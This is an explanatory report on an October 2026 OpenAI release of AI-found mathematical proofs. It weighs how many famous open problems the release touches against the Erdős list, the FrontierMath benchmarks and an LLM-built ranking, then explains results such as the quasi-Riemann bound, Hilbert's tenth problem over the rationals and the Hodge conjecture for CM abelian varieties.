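The October release settles many questions that appear on published problem lists, but OpenAI did not necessarily take them from those lists. A well-known problem usually appears in many places. Nelson's colouring problem has circulated among mathematicians since the 1950s. It is also number 508 on the Erdős problems website, and it appears in language models' ranking of 500 important problems and in a benchmark that Epoch AI published five weeks before the release. Family 158 rules out five colours, the natural next step after de Grey ruled out four. OpenAI could have taken that question from any of these places or from a research paper.

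The mathematician Henry Wilton complained that OpenAI had not said how it selected the problems, and wrote that any serious scientific discussion of the company's tools needs this information. His comments appear in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of short responses from the days after the release.

Readers can't tell from the manuscript titles where the problems came from either. Family 164 is about "Hindman's finite sums and products conjecture", which is also Erdős problem 172. Someone who found it on the Erdős site could still have used Hindman's name.

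The tallies below therefore measure overlap between the release and lists that other people drew up. Adding them would be misleading, because a famous problem can be on four lists and be counted four times.

### The Erdős problems

Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Bloom began to collect them for his own use in early 2023, because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved, and he launched the website with a couple of hundred (Quanta Magazine). By 1 September 2026 it held 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom also includes problems by other people that Erdős liked and popularised, such as Nelson's.

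Erdős stated some problems ambiguously, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. A problem is "open" on the site if Bloom and his readers know of no solution. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but for some of them somebody had only rediscovered or verified a proof that had existed for years.

At least eight families in the October release match problems on the site. The table pairs family numbers from *OpenAI Math Collection* with problem numbers from Adamczewski and Bloom.

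| Family | Erdős problem | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 158 | 508 | How many colours does the plane need if points one unit apart must differ in colour? |
| 159 | 3 | If the reciprocals of a set of whole numbers add up to infinity, must the set contain evenly spaced sequences of every length? |
| 160 | 138 | How far must one count before every two-colouring of the numbers contains k evenly spaced ones of the same colour, and does this length outgrow every exponential in k? |
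| 164 | 172 | However one colours the whole numbers with finitely many colours, are there arbitrarily large finite sets whose sums and products all share a colour? |
| 166 | 1083 | How few different distances can n points have in three or more dimensions? |
| 167 | 89 | How few different distances can n points have in the plane? |
| 171 | 181 | If every two points of a network have a red or a blue line between them, how many points force an n-dimensional cube in one colour, and is a constant times $2^n$ enough? |
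| 181 | 184 | Does every network of n points split into at most a constant times n cycles and single lines? |

Family 158 is only a partial result on its problem. Most of the other titles read like full solutions, but some of those results may also be partial, because Xie found that some titles in the release leave out restrictions.

Eight is probably an undercount. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists only 103 of the 372 families and leaves out nearly all of number theory, one of Erdős's main subjects. The table also covers only matches with the problems that Bloom picked for a benchmark. Nearly 600 other Erdős problems were open at the time.

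### FrontierMath Erdős

That benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, is the best available check on the results, because Bloom fixed its contents in August 2026, before the October release. He chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems. They come from 65 numbered entries on his site, because Nelson's problem supplies three and problem 713 supplies two. He tried to choose conjectures so that solving one would not immediately solve another. The exception is Nelson's problem, where at most one of the three proposed answers can be right.

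A model has to settle each conjecture in Lean on a budget of $300. It has no internet access but can use an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. In August GPT‑6 Astra settled two conjectures (3%), while GPT‑5.6 Sol, GPT‑5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

Astra's two successes were a disproof of problem 74, about colouring infinite networks, and a proof of problem 126, about the prime factors of sums. They cost $218 and $247. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average, including failed attempts.

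Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with the same model, often with larger budgets. These produced three more solutions, including a disproof of problem 1, which dates from 1931. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about 11 times as much as the benchmark run. Part of the extra money went on repeated attempts at the same problems. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts but problem 548 in only one of three.

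By 29 October, humans and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68. On the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI credits OpenAI's October release with "many" of these but gives no number.

Astra solved five of the 17 in Epoch AI's own runs, which leaves 12 that only outsiders solved. None of the eight families in the table concerns any of Astra's five. If all eight settle the benchmark's version of their problem, the release accounts for between eight and 12 of the 63 conjectures that Astra left open. That range counts family 158 as a disproof of the conjecture that the answer to Nelson's problem is exactly five. The release could also contain new proofs of some of Astra's five.

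Eight to 12 out of 63 is 13% to 19%. This is closer to a success rate than any figure that could be calculated from the 4,000 posed problems, because OpenAI had no say in which 63 conjectures were included. Bloom chose them for their significance, so OpenAI is unlikely to have withheld a solution as too minor to publish. However, OpenAI has not said whether it posed all 63. If it posed only half, the model's success rate on those would be twice as high.

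Astra's 3% can't be fairly compared with the October results, because Astra's proofs had to be in Lean and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many attempts the October results took. Still, Bloom estimated in August that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre, and the October release probably added more than that.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI's other benchmark of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, covers more of mathematics but includes only problems whose solution is something a computer program can test, such as a polynomial, a network or an algorithm. Its editors are Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik. The benchmark grew to 50 problems on 31 July 2026.

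Epoch AI sorts the problems into four grades. A "Moderately Interesting" problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. A "Solid Result" would please a strong researcher in the area. A "Major Advance" would get the attention of people across a broad field such as number theory, and a "Breakthrough" would interest the median mathematician in any field. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, because the object may not exist or may be too large to check.

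The change log for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* credits no solution to the October release. In late November its latest entry was dated 16 September, so the lack of a credit may only mean that Epoch AI had not updated the log. But Epoch AI did update the Erdős benchmark in October to account for the release, which makes it more likely that *FrontierMath* had nothing to add.

Given the benchmark's design, little overlap is to be expected. For example, one benchmark problem asked for a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A computer can check a proposed answer in moments, and Epoch AI has listed the problem as solved by AI since August, when a team using Claude reported a solution. Family 179 in the October release deals with the circulant Hadamard conjecture, which says that no Hadamard matrix with more than four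 rows can have each row equal to the row above shifted by one place. A proof that no such matrix exists contains no object for a program to test, so a question like this can be in the benchmark only if a counterexample seems possible. Like such a proof, most of the October results are general arguments.

OpenAI is also the only organisation that has bought access to the benchmark's checking programs, so it could have run its model on all of these problems and known at once which answers were right. If it did, any problems the model failed to solve would be among the more than 3,600 posed problems about which nothing is public.

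### Hilbert's problems

The German mathematician David Hilbert published a list of 23 problems after a lecture in Paris in 1900, and it shaped much of the following century's research. Some are closer to research programmes than to precise questions, so people still disagree about how many remain open.

The October release has clear links to two of Hilbert's problems. One is the eighth, which collects several questions about prime numbers, including the Riemann hypothesis. The release's zeta-function result is a partial result on that hypothesis.

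Hilbert's tenth problem asks for a method of deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. The original problem was settled in 1970, when mathematicians learned that no such method exists, so it would be wrong to credit AI with solving it. Family 004 fully solves a later version by proving that no such method exists for solutions in fractions either. That version stayed open for another half-century, as Leech and colleagues explain.

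### The Millennium Prize Problems

The October release doesn't fully solve any of the six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. It contains partial results on two of them: the zero-free strip for the Riemann hypothesis and the CM case of the Hodge conjecture in family 032.

Other solutions came out within weeks of the release but are not part of it. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September. The October catalogue has a family on the same equations, number 376, but it is about using a flowing fluid to carry out computations. OpenAI's separate announcement of 26 October included a result on quantum field theory that bears on a third prize problem, about Yang–Mills theory.

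Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models on 20 November, as djbinder reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). For the zeta function, this supersedes the October bound of 7/8, which had been the strongest result of its kind for about six weeks.

### ProofAtlas and its top 500

Leech and colleagues report that the apparent proofs in the release cover 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics. Language models made this ranking, which comes from ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), part of a website that tracks mathematical papers, formalizations and open problems.

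The models compare problems in pairs, and a statistical model turns their judgments into a single ranking, much as chess ratings are calculated from the results of many games. Judgments by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have a weight of 1.00. Those by two Chinese model families have slightly less, 0.95 for GLM and 0.90 for DeepSeek. The current edition draws on a pool of 1,273 problems. "Importance" covers the significance of a solution and the problem's centrality to its field, reach into other fields, fame, broader recognition and practical impact.

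The figure of 90 must come from matching done separately from ProofAtlas' own page. That page's edition is dated 6 October, the day of the release, and lists only six entries with a claimed solution under review and another 11 with a disputed claim.

Some matches are easy to see. ProofAtlas lists Cannon's conjecture, about groups whose geometry resembles that of three-dimensional hyperbolic space, and Wilton says it is also on OpenAI's list. The combinatorial invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials is family 168, and the area law for two-dimensional quantum systems is family 265.

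Other entries show why the count of 90 might not mean 90 complete and separate solutions. Nelson's colouring problem is in the top 500, but the October release solves only part of it. ProofAtlas also has two entries about derandomizing logarithmic space, which means showing that random choices don't help a computer with very little memory. Family 103 proves a chain of equalities that may well account for both entries.

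Partial results are especially hard to tally here because ProofAtlas had already labelled 243 of the 500 problems as open with some special cases solved, and solving another special case would not change that label.

If the 90 are right, the release covers 18% of the ranking. Assuming each entry corresponds to one family, about a quarter of the 372 families answer a top-500 problem. OpenAI posed 4,000 problems, about three times as many as the whole ProofAtlas pool contains, so at least 2,700 must have come from outside it, unless OpenAI split some problems into several tasks. Leech and colleagues call all 4,000 "major", using the word more loosely than ProofAtlas does.

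The mix of subjects weakly suggests that the problems came from a broad search across mathematics rather than from one specialised list. Theoretical computer science makes up 11% of the ProofAtlas ranking and 11% of the families in the October release. For combinatorics the shares are 7% and 10%, though the ProofAtlas category also includes discrete geometry. A release drawn mainly from the Erdős problems would have had far more combinatorics. However, OpenAI's choice of what to publish could have changed the proportions a good deal.

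### What a ranking says about importance

Bloom acknowledges that his selections are subjective. Epoch AI quotes him as saying of FrontierMath: Open Problems that every mathematician will see some entries and think "why on earth did they include that?" He considers the job well done if the same person finds other entries that obviously belong. His choice of an Erdős problem is therefore good evidence that one well-informed specialist finds it important, but his omission of a problem is much weaker evidence that it is unimportant. He omitted some open problems for which Erdős had offered large prizes and included many that never had a prize.

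Expert judgments also change. In March, Epoch AI removed a problem from FrontierMath: Open Problems because a solution would not have been publishable in its own right. In July it removed another, about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points), because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough.

The ProofAtlas ranking has a different weakness. The language models that produced it learned about mathematics largely from what people have written, and they were asked to consider fame, among other things. A high rank probably reflects how often mathematicians have called a problem important. The ranking should work well for the Riemann hypothesis, but rather badly for a question that matters greatly to 20 specialists who rarely write about why.

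ProofAtlas estimates the uncertainty in each rank by recomputing the ranking 1,000 times from resampled comparisons. The resulting ranges show how much a rank depends on which comparisons the models made. They can't reveal a bias that all the models share, and using four model families helps only if their biases differ. ProofAtlas warns that the ranking is not an expert consensus.

Specialists' reactions are a useful check on both kinds of list. The group theorist Xiaolei Wu wrote in Proofs and Prompts that the release contained almost all the major open problems in his field. He mentioned the Boone–Higman conjecture and the question of whether Thompson's group F is amenable, and noted with some relief that the Whitehead conjecture remained open. The question about Thompson's group is also in ProofAtlas' top 500, so the language models' selection matches a specialist's judgment on that problem.

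Wu added that some people were still saying the solved problems in their own fields were not so important. They may be right, but a problem can look less important once a machine has solved it. A list fixed beforehand, such as Bloom's 68 conjectures, guards against this bias and against calling a problem major because its solution made the news.

No list can rank the solutions. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture about which networks must contain every tree of a given size, had been open since 1962 and was known as one of the most tantalising questions in its area. Adamczewski and Bloom say Astra's proof is surprisingly short. Such a proof may contain an idea that people can use elsewhere, or only a trick that works once. In the commentary on FrontierMath: Open Problems that Epoch AI published, one contributor suggests asking whether a solution's methods are new and whether they solve other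 problems, and warns that the answers may take years or decades to become clear.

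## Results in number theory, geometry, analysis and physics

About four fifths of the October release lies outside combinatorics and theoretical computer science. *OpenAI Math Collection* gives exact counts only for these two fields, which together have 77 families and 123 manuscripts. After the three withdrawals, the release had 372 families and 719 manuscripts, so the other fields account for 295 families (79%) and 596 manuscripts (83%). The full catalogue is in an overview file in OpenAI's repository.

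The family numbers roughly show how the rest divides by field. Computer science families are numbered 102 to 142 and combinatorics families 155 to 192, so OpenAI seems to have numbered the families field by field. The table lists other known families in this order. Only the two sets of counts are exact, and the boundaries between the other fields are estimates.

| Family numbers | Likely field | Known examples |
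|---|---|---|
| 1–101 | Number theory, then algebraic, convex and metric geometry | Zeta function (003), Hilbert's tenth problem (004), Hodge conjecture (032), Mahler's conjecture (087) |
| 102–142 | Theoretical computer science (40 families, 73 manuscripts) | Unique Games Conjecture (102) |
| 143–154 | Unknown | |
| 155–192 | Combinatorics (37 families, 50 manuscripts) | Borsuk's conjecture (156) |
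| 193–228 | Algebra | Saxl's conjecture (205), Foulkes' conjecture (210) |
| 229–239 | Probability | The Thorp shuffle (238) |
| 240–264 | Logic, perhaps with a neighbouring field | The Partition Principle (244) |
| 265–284 | Quantum physics and quantum computing | Area laws (265), mutually unbiased bases (266) |
| 285–376 | Mixed | Computation with fluids (376) |

On this reading, number theory and geometry, at the front of the catalogue, account for about 100 families, more than a quarter of the total. Logic's share is small, with six certain families in its stretch and at most 26 numbers between the last known family in probability and the first in quantum physics. Analysis doesn't appear in the table, but its families probably fall in the long last stretch. Leech and colleagues write that the release covers "most broad areas of mathematics", which suggests that a few are absent, but the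 gaps in the table are too wide to tell which.

### The zeta function and the primes

Family 003 drew the most attention. The Straits Times article *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) singles it out from more than 350 findings. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts that he had considered such a result "complete science fiction".

It concerns the Riemann zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the sum

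$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

Mathematicians extend the function to complex values of s. Its nontrivial zeros all lie in the critical strip, where the real part of s is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, where the real part is 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that some band of fixed width along the edge of the strip contains no zeros. The model proved this for the band where the real part is greater than 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the centre line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and the theorem therefore rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

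The zeros matter because they control how evenly the primes are spread. Let $\psi(x)$ be a weighted count of the primes up to x, in which each prime p counts as $\log p$ (and so does each of its powers). Apart from a few terms that stay small, there is an exact formula for it:

$$\psi(x)=x-\sum_{\rho}\frac{x^{\rho}}{\rho},$$

where $\rho$ runs over the nontrivial zeros. The main term is x, and each zero adds an oscillation around it. A zero with real part $\beta$ adds one of size $x^{\beta}/|\rho|$, so the zeros furthest to the right do the most damage. If no $\beta$ exceeds 7/8, all the oscillations together come to roughly $x^{7/8}$ at most, ignoring powers of $\log x$. Taking the weights off again gives a similar bound on the difference between the true number of primes up to x and the standard estimate for it, the logarithmic integral $\int_2^x dt/\log t$.

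At $x = 10^{16}$, the new bound on the error is about $10^{14}$, or 100 trillion, which is more than a third of the roughly 279 trillion primes below $10^{16}$. The Riemann hypothesis gives a bound of about $x^{1/2}$, which is $10^{8}$, or 100 million. The standard estimate is off by only about 3.2 million there, so the 7/8 bound is not useful for numbers of this size.

The bound's relative error shrinks as x grows. At $x = 10^{160}$ the bound is about $10^{140}$, while there are around $2.7\times10^{157}$ primes up to x, so the estimate is wrong by at most about four parts in a billion billion. The best earlier bound, from 1958, also gave a relative error that shrinks as x grows, but more slowly than $x^{-\delta}$ for every fixed $\delta > 0$.

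The theorem also covers every Dirichlet L-function. These functions are similar to the zeta function and describe primes in arithmetic progressions, such as the primes that end in 7. The theorem therefore excludes Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros very close to 1 that would make some progressions contain far fewer primes than expected. Many theorems in number theory contain a constant that mathematicians could not compute because they could not rule out a Siegel zero.

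Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called the implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and said that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker statement. This seems right for theorems that require saving only some fixed power of x, but 7/8 can be too weak where the size of the exponent matters. For example, the simplest use of the bound shows that a progression whose starting number and common difference q have no common factor contains a prime below roughly $q^8$. Other methods had already lowered this to about $q^5$.

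The proof contains a new sieve, a method for estimating how many numbers remain after multiples of various primes are removed. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who with Radziwiłł pioneered some of the techniques used in the proof, told Quanta Magazine that it was "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had expected a result like this to need new concepts.

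The number theorist Frank Calegari reviewed several of the results in a blog post of 8 October, "A brief digest of some new OpenAI results". In a passage quoted by Leech and colleagues, he called this one "a very strong intermediate result" and said nobody had imagined a proof of it that didn't also prove the Riemann hypothesis. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University told Quanta Magazine that it was the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far, "by quite a margin".

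The theorem has a Lean version, and Leech and colleagues link to a separate replication of the check. They see no practical use for the theorem. It removes chance from some algorithms, including a well-known test for whether a number is prime, but the versions that rely on chance are already fast.

Lichtman's ranking lasted about a month, until Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November. That proof cut the guaranteed error at $10^{16}$ from around 100 trillion to around 100 million. The Riemann hypothesis concerns only the zeta function and by itself implies nothing about the other Dirichlet L-functions, so the October theorem could still be useful for primes in arithmetic progressions, unless the November argument extends to those functions too.

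### Equations with solutions in fractions

Family 004 is about equations such as $y^2 = x^3 - 2$. This one has a solution in whole numbers, x = 3 and y = 5, and also solutions in fractions, such as x = 129/100 and y = 383/1000. Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals asks for an algorithm that decides, for any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions.

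Equations that have a solution are easy to recognise, because a computer can try all combinations of fractions one after another until it finds one that works. If there is no solution, the search runs forever without showing that none exists. The question is whether a better method can always recognise the equations that have no solution.

No method can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The 1970 proof of this shows that for each computer program, one can write down a polynomial equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program eventually stops. A method that worked for all equations would therefore also determine, for every program, whether it stops, and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

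The natural way to extend the proof to fractions is to find a polynomial $p(t, x_1, \dots, x_k)$ for which $p = 0$ has a solution in fractions $x_1, \dots, x_k$ exactly when the fraction $t$ is a whole number. One could then take any equation in whole numbers and add the condition $p = 0$ once for each unknown. Squaring these equations and adding them up would give a single equation, because a sum of squares of fractions is zero only if every term is zero. An algorithm for fractions would then also decide the whole-number problem, which no algorithm can do.

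Nobody has found a suitable polynomial. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's 62-page proof does not use one, but it depends on two other manuscripts in the release.

The first is "A pointwise 2-converse for elliptic curves with rational two-torsion". Elliptic curves are equations roughly like $y^2 = x^3 - 2$, and it can be very hard to tell whether one has infinitely many solutions in fractions. Converse theorems let mathematicians deduce this from information attached to a single prime, in this case 2. In 2024 and 2025 two teams, one of which included Alpöge, settled a related problem, Hilbert's tenth problem for the integers of every number field (systems that extend the ordinary whole numbers by roots of polynomials). Their main tool was elliptic curves with a controlled supply of solutions.

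The second is "Fontaine–Mazur modularity at the prime 2". The Fontaine–Mazur conjecture predicts which of the symmetries that number theorists study come from geometry. Modularity results connect such symmetries with modular forms, a very regular kind of function. One such result was the decisive step in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The usual methods often have to exclude the prime 2.

The main paper, which has no Lean version, would fully solve the problem for fractions. On 10 October Leech and colleagues described both supporting results as unconfirmed. The elliptic-curve paper's file name is dated 7 October, a day after the release, so the paper may be one of the 14 manuscripts that OpenAI revised that day. Checking the answer by hand requires working through all three papers, and the two supporting ones are probably harder to check than the main one.

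### The Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties

The Hodge conjecture is about shapes defined by polynomial equations in spaces with complex coordinates. Topologists describe the holes in such a shape with cohomology classes. Some of these classes come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations. Every class that comes from such a smaller shape passes a certain test from calculus, and a class with rational coefficients that passes the test is called a Hodge class. The conjecture is that every Hodge class is a combination of classes that come from these smaller shapes.

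William Hodge presented the first version of the Hodge conjecture in 1950. Cao's *André Weil and the Hodge Conjecture* describes how opinion then turned against it. At first the conjecture looked like a natural extension of a theorem by Solomon Lefschetz, who had proved it for Hodge classes of the lowest interesting degree. If all other Hodge classes were built from products of these, the conjecture would follow from his theorem. In the 1960s David Mumford and John Tate tried to prove it this way for abelian varieties, until Mumford found one of dimension four with Hodge classes that are not built from such products.

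Mumford's example was a CM abelian variety. An abelian variety is a generalised doughnut that can have any number of dimensions. The simplest kind comes from taking a lattice of points in the complex plane and gluing together any two points of the plane that differ by a lattice point. For most lattices, the only numbers that multiply the lattice into itself are the whole numbers. The square lattice also allows multiplication by i, which turns it by 90 degrees. This extra symmetry is called complex multiplication, or CM. In higher dimensions, CM abelian varieties are those with as much of this symmetry as possible.

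In 1965 Tate told André Weil about Mumford's example. Weil soon saw that it belonged to a much larger family of varieties, which need only a milder symmetry to have extra Hodge classes. Mathematicians now call these extra classes Weil classes. Weil was one of the first to doubt the Hodge conjecture, and Cao thinks he may have come closer than almost anyone else to a counterexample.

Family 032 contains a proof of the conjecture for CM abelian varieties of every dimension. Earlier results for abelian varieties were mostly limited to low dimensions, such as Eyal Markman's 2025 proof for dimension four. The new proof applies to Mumford's example and all related CM varieties in higher dimensions, but not to the many members of Weil's family without complex multiplication. One of the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew was about Weil classes in dimension eight, according to Retraction Watch.

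Cao also repeats a rumour that OpenAI had probably found a counterexample to the Hodge conjecture. The October release instead supports the conjecture by showing that it holds for the class of varieties where difficulties first appeared, though a counterexample could still exist among other varieties.

The main result has no Lean version, and checking it has been slow. On 28 November, more than seven weeks after the release, Век's *Математики не всегда понимают доказательства, которые находит ИИ* (2026), a report in a Russian online newspaper, used it as the main example of an AI proof that specialists struggle to verify or understand. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, had written the day after the release that apparently no human had yet understood "just about *any* of these proofs". That changed within two weeks for the zeta function proof, partly because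 the inventors of the methods it used were available to read it, an advantage the Hodge paper seems to have lacked.

### Needles, waves and the Kakeya conjecture

The best-known result in analysis concerns the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a puzzle about turning a needle. In the plane, a Kakeya set is a set that contains a line segment of length one in every direction. A disc of diameter one is an example, but Abram Besicovitch showed about a century ago that a Kakeya set can have zero area. The conjecture is that a Kakeya set in n-dimensional space is still large in the sense that it always has dimension n.

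Dimension here measures how many small boxes it takes to cover a set. Covering a solid four-dimensional cube of side one with boxes of side 1/1000 takes $1000^4$ of them, or a trillion. A set of dimension 3.06 needs only about $1000^{3.06}$, or 1.5 billion. Before 2026, the best proven bound for Kakeya sets in four dimensions was about 3.06. The conjecture was proved in the plane in 1971, and Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl settled the three-dimensional case in 2025, which left dimension four as the next case.

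The October release includes a manuscript on the four-dimensional case of the conjecture. Even a complete proof of that case leaves dimensions five and above open.

Within three weeks, on 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of a much stronger theorem, the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. According to 观点新媒体's *OpenAI宣布三项科学新成果 数学与计算机成果通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news report, this also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, and the proof has passed a check in Lean.

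A wave that starts out spread over a large region can focus to a sharp peak at a particular moment, as light does at the focal point of a lens. In his 1991 local smoothing conjecture, Christopher Sogge proposed that such peaks can't last, so a wave is much smoother when averaged over a short period than it may be at its worst moment. The conjecture gives the exact amount of smoothness gained.

Needles are relevant because a wave can be split into packets that each travel along a thin straight tube. Suppose the tubes have width $\delta$ and length one. In n dimensions there are about $\delta^{-(n-1)}$ clearly different directions, and each tube has volume about $\delta^{n-1}$, so one tube in each direction gives a total volume of about one. If a Kakeya set had less than full dimension, all these tubes could be packed into a region of much smaller volume, where they would overlap heavily. Sending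 a packet down each tube would then produce a wave that stays concentrated for longer than local smoothing allows, so Kakeya sets must have full dimension.

The local smoothing theorem applies in every dimension, including four, so the result in the October manuscript no longer depends on the manuscript's own argument, though that argument may still be more direct.

### Geometry, topology and algebra

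A result in metric geometry, family 089, can be illustrated with a road map on which the distance between two places is the length of the shortest route. The task is to give each place a list of coordinates so that the differences between any two places' coordinates add up to the distance between them by road. For four places in a ring, the corners of a square give exactly the right distances.

Some very simple networks can't be reproduced exactly. Suppose a road of length one joins each of three towns to each of two hubs. Any two towns are then a distance of two apart, and so are the two hubs. The distances between like pairs (two towns or two hubs) add up to eight, while those between mixed pairs (a town and a hub) add up to six. But along a single coordinate, the total for like pairs can never exceed the total for mixed pairs. If we cut the line at any point, with s towns and t hubs to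 its left, the cut separates $(s-t)(s-t-1)$ more mixed pairs than like pairs, and this is never negative for whole numbers. Adding up over all cuts and all coordinates gives the same inequality for the full lists. So if no distance shrinks, at least one must grow by a factor of at least 8/6, or about 1.33.

The size of this factor, called the distortion, was an open question for planar networks, which can be drawn without roads crossing. For n places, the best general bound grew like the square root of $\log n$. Some planar networks need a factor arbitrarily close to 2, but nobody knew whether a single factor would work for all planar networks, whatever their size. "Bounded-distortion L1 embeddings of planar and bounded-treewidth graphs" (family 089) shows that one does. This settles the planar case of a broader conjecture about all families of networks that exclude some fixed pattern.

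In topology, the most detailed comment comes from Roman Sauer, who recognised his own work in the model's solutions to problems 207 and 335. He and Sabine Braun had written a paper on macroscopic scalar curvature, which measures how a space curves by comparing the volumes of fairly large balls with those in flat space. They replaced the space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems evolve over a long time. Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts that this trick, together with a later extension by Hannah Alpert, appeared in both "deeply creative solutions". He considers the two problems as far apart as two problems could be.

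Sauer's account resembles what Dunn said about the zeta function. In both cases, the model took tools from recent papers and applied them where their inventors had not. Two cases are too few to describe hundreds of proofs, but they are consistent with a model that can draw on a very large literature and connect distant parts of it. They also suggest that specialists will find some of the proofs easier to understand than their length implies.

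Two results in algebra concern the symmetric group, the group of all rearrangements of n objects. Algebraists study how this group can act on spaces of various dimensions. Each such action, called a representation, splits into basic ones called irreducible representations. Representations can also be multiplied together, and their dimensions multiply accordingly.

For three objects there are three irreducible representations, with dimensions 1, 1 and 2. Multiplying the one of dimension 2 by itself gives a representation of dimension 4, which splits into one copy of each of the three. Jan Saxl conjectured in 2012 that whenever n is a triangular number (3, 6, 10, 15 and so on), the product of one particular irreducible representation with itself contains every irreducible representation at least once. Earlier theorems needed three or more copies of it in the product. Family 205, "Saxl's conjecture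 and universal tensor squares", addresses the original question, which allows only two.

Foulkes' conjecture compares two ways of sorting objects into groups. Six objects can form three pairs in 15 ways, but two triples in only 10. In general, if a is smaller than b, there are at least as many ways of forming b groups of size a as a groups of size b. The conjecture, from 1950, is that this also holds for each type of symmetry separately, meaning that every irreducible representation occurs at least as often in the first collection as in the second. By the 2010s mathematicians had proved it when a is at most five. The title of family 210 announces the next case, six, along with a result on "quadratic stabilization". This is a partial result, because the cases from seven upwards remain open except where b is large enough for other theorems to apply.

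### Quantum matter and fluids

In mathematical physics, family 265 is about how entangled the parts of a material are. Two parts are entangled when the quantum state of one can't be fully described without the other. In a flat grid of atoms, a block of 100 by 100 contains 10,000 atoms, but only about 400 lie along its edge. In a typical quantum state, the entanglement between the block and its surroundings would be proportional to the number of atoms in the block. Physicists expect that in the lowest-energy state of many real materials, it is proportional to the number of atoms along the edge instead, and they call this an area law.

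Physicists expect the area law to hold for gapped systems, in which the lowest energy level is separated from the next by a fixed amount however large the grid is. Matthew Hastings proved the law for one-dimensional chains of atoms in 2007. In two dimensions, later proofs needed extra assumptions, for example that the lowest-energy state minimises every local part of the energy at once. Family 265 is titled "Area laws and tensor networks for two-dimensional gapped systems". Tensor networks are compact descriptions of quantum states that work well when entanglement is low, as it is under an area law. A two-dimensional area law would help explain why physicists can simulate many materials on ordinary computers, even though describing a general quantum state of 10,000 atoms would take more numbers than any computer could store.

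Family 376, "Universal computation in forced Navier–Stokes flows", treats a fluid as a computer. Work of this type encodes the steps of a program in the fluid's motion. In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas did this for a fluid without friction in a curved three-dimensional space. In their flow, a particle enters a certain region exactly when a given program stops. No algorithm can predict for every program whether it will stop, so none can predict where every particle will go, even given an exact description of the flow.

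Friction makes such constructions harder because it smooths out the fine detail that stores the information. In a forced flow, the outside force can make up for this loss. But the force also limits what the result implies about nature, since a mathematician may choose one that would never occur in a river or weather system.

OpenAI announced the strongest result on quantum fields that autumn separately, as one of its three discoveries of 26 October. It proves that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The mass gap, the other half of that Millennium Prize problem, was still open in late November.

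## Results in combinatorics, theoretical computer science and logic

Theoretical computer science and combinatorics make up the other fifth of the release. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow had Anthropic's model Claude build a web catalogue of these results, *OpenAI Math Collection*, which covers all 77 families in the two fields. The catalogue also has 26 families from other fields, including nine in logic and computability and eight in quantum computing. These are only a selection, so the counts don't show how much of the release belongs to those fields.

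Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More*, the morning after the release, that if the proofs hold up, his field had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. He singled out three results: the Unique Games Conjecture, a theorem about randomness and memory, and a faster way to multiply matrices. He cautioned that none of the results brings anyone closer to settling P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

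### The Unique Games Conjecture

A unique game is a puzzle in which each unknown must get one of k labels. Every constraint links two unknowns, and for each label of one it allows exactly one label of the other. The aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible.

In a small example, three unknowns x, y and z each get a label 0, 1 or 2, and addition wraps around so that 2 + 1 = 0. The constraints are y = x + 1, z = y + 1 and z = x + 1. The first two give z = x + 2, which contradicts the third. The best labelling therefore satisfies two of the three constraints, for example with x = 0, y = 1 and z = 2.

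If some labelling satisfies every constraint, a computer can find it easily. It picks a label for one unknown, and the constraints force the labels of its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on. If this leads to a contradiction, the computer tries a different label for the first unknown. Each connected part of the puzzle needs at most k attempts.

This method fails when the best labelling violates even one constraint in a hundred. Nobody knows in advance which constraints those are, and a chain of a hundred forced labels will probably run through at least one of them, after which every label may be wrong. Random labels don't help much either, because they satisfy only one constraint in k on average.

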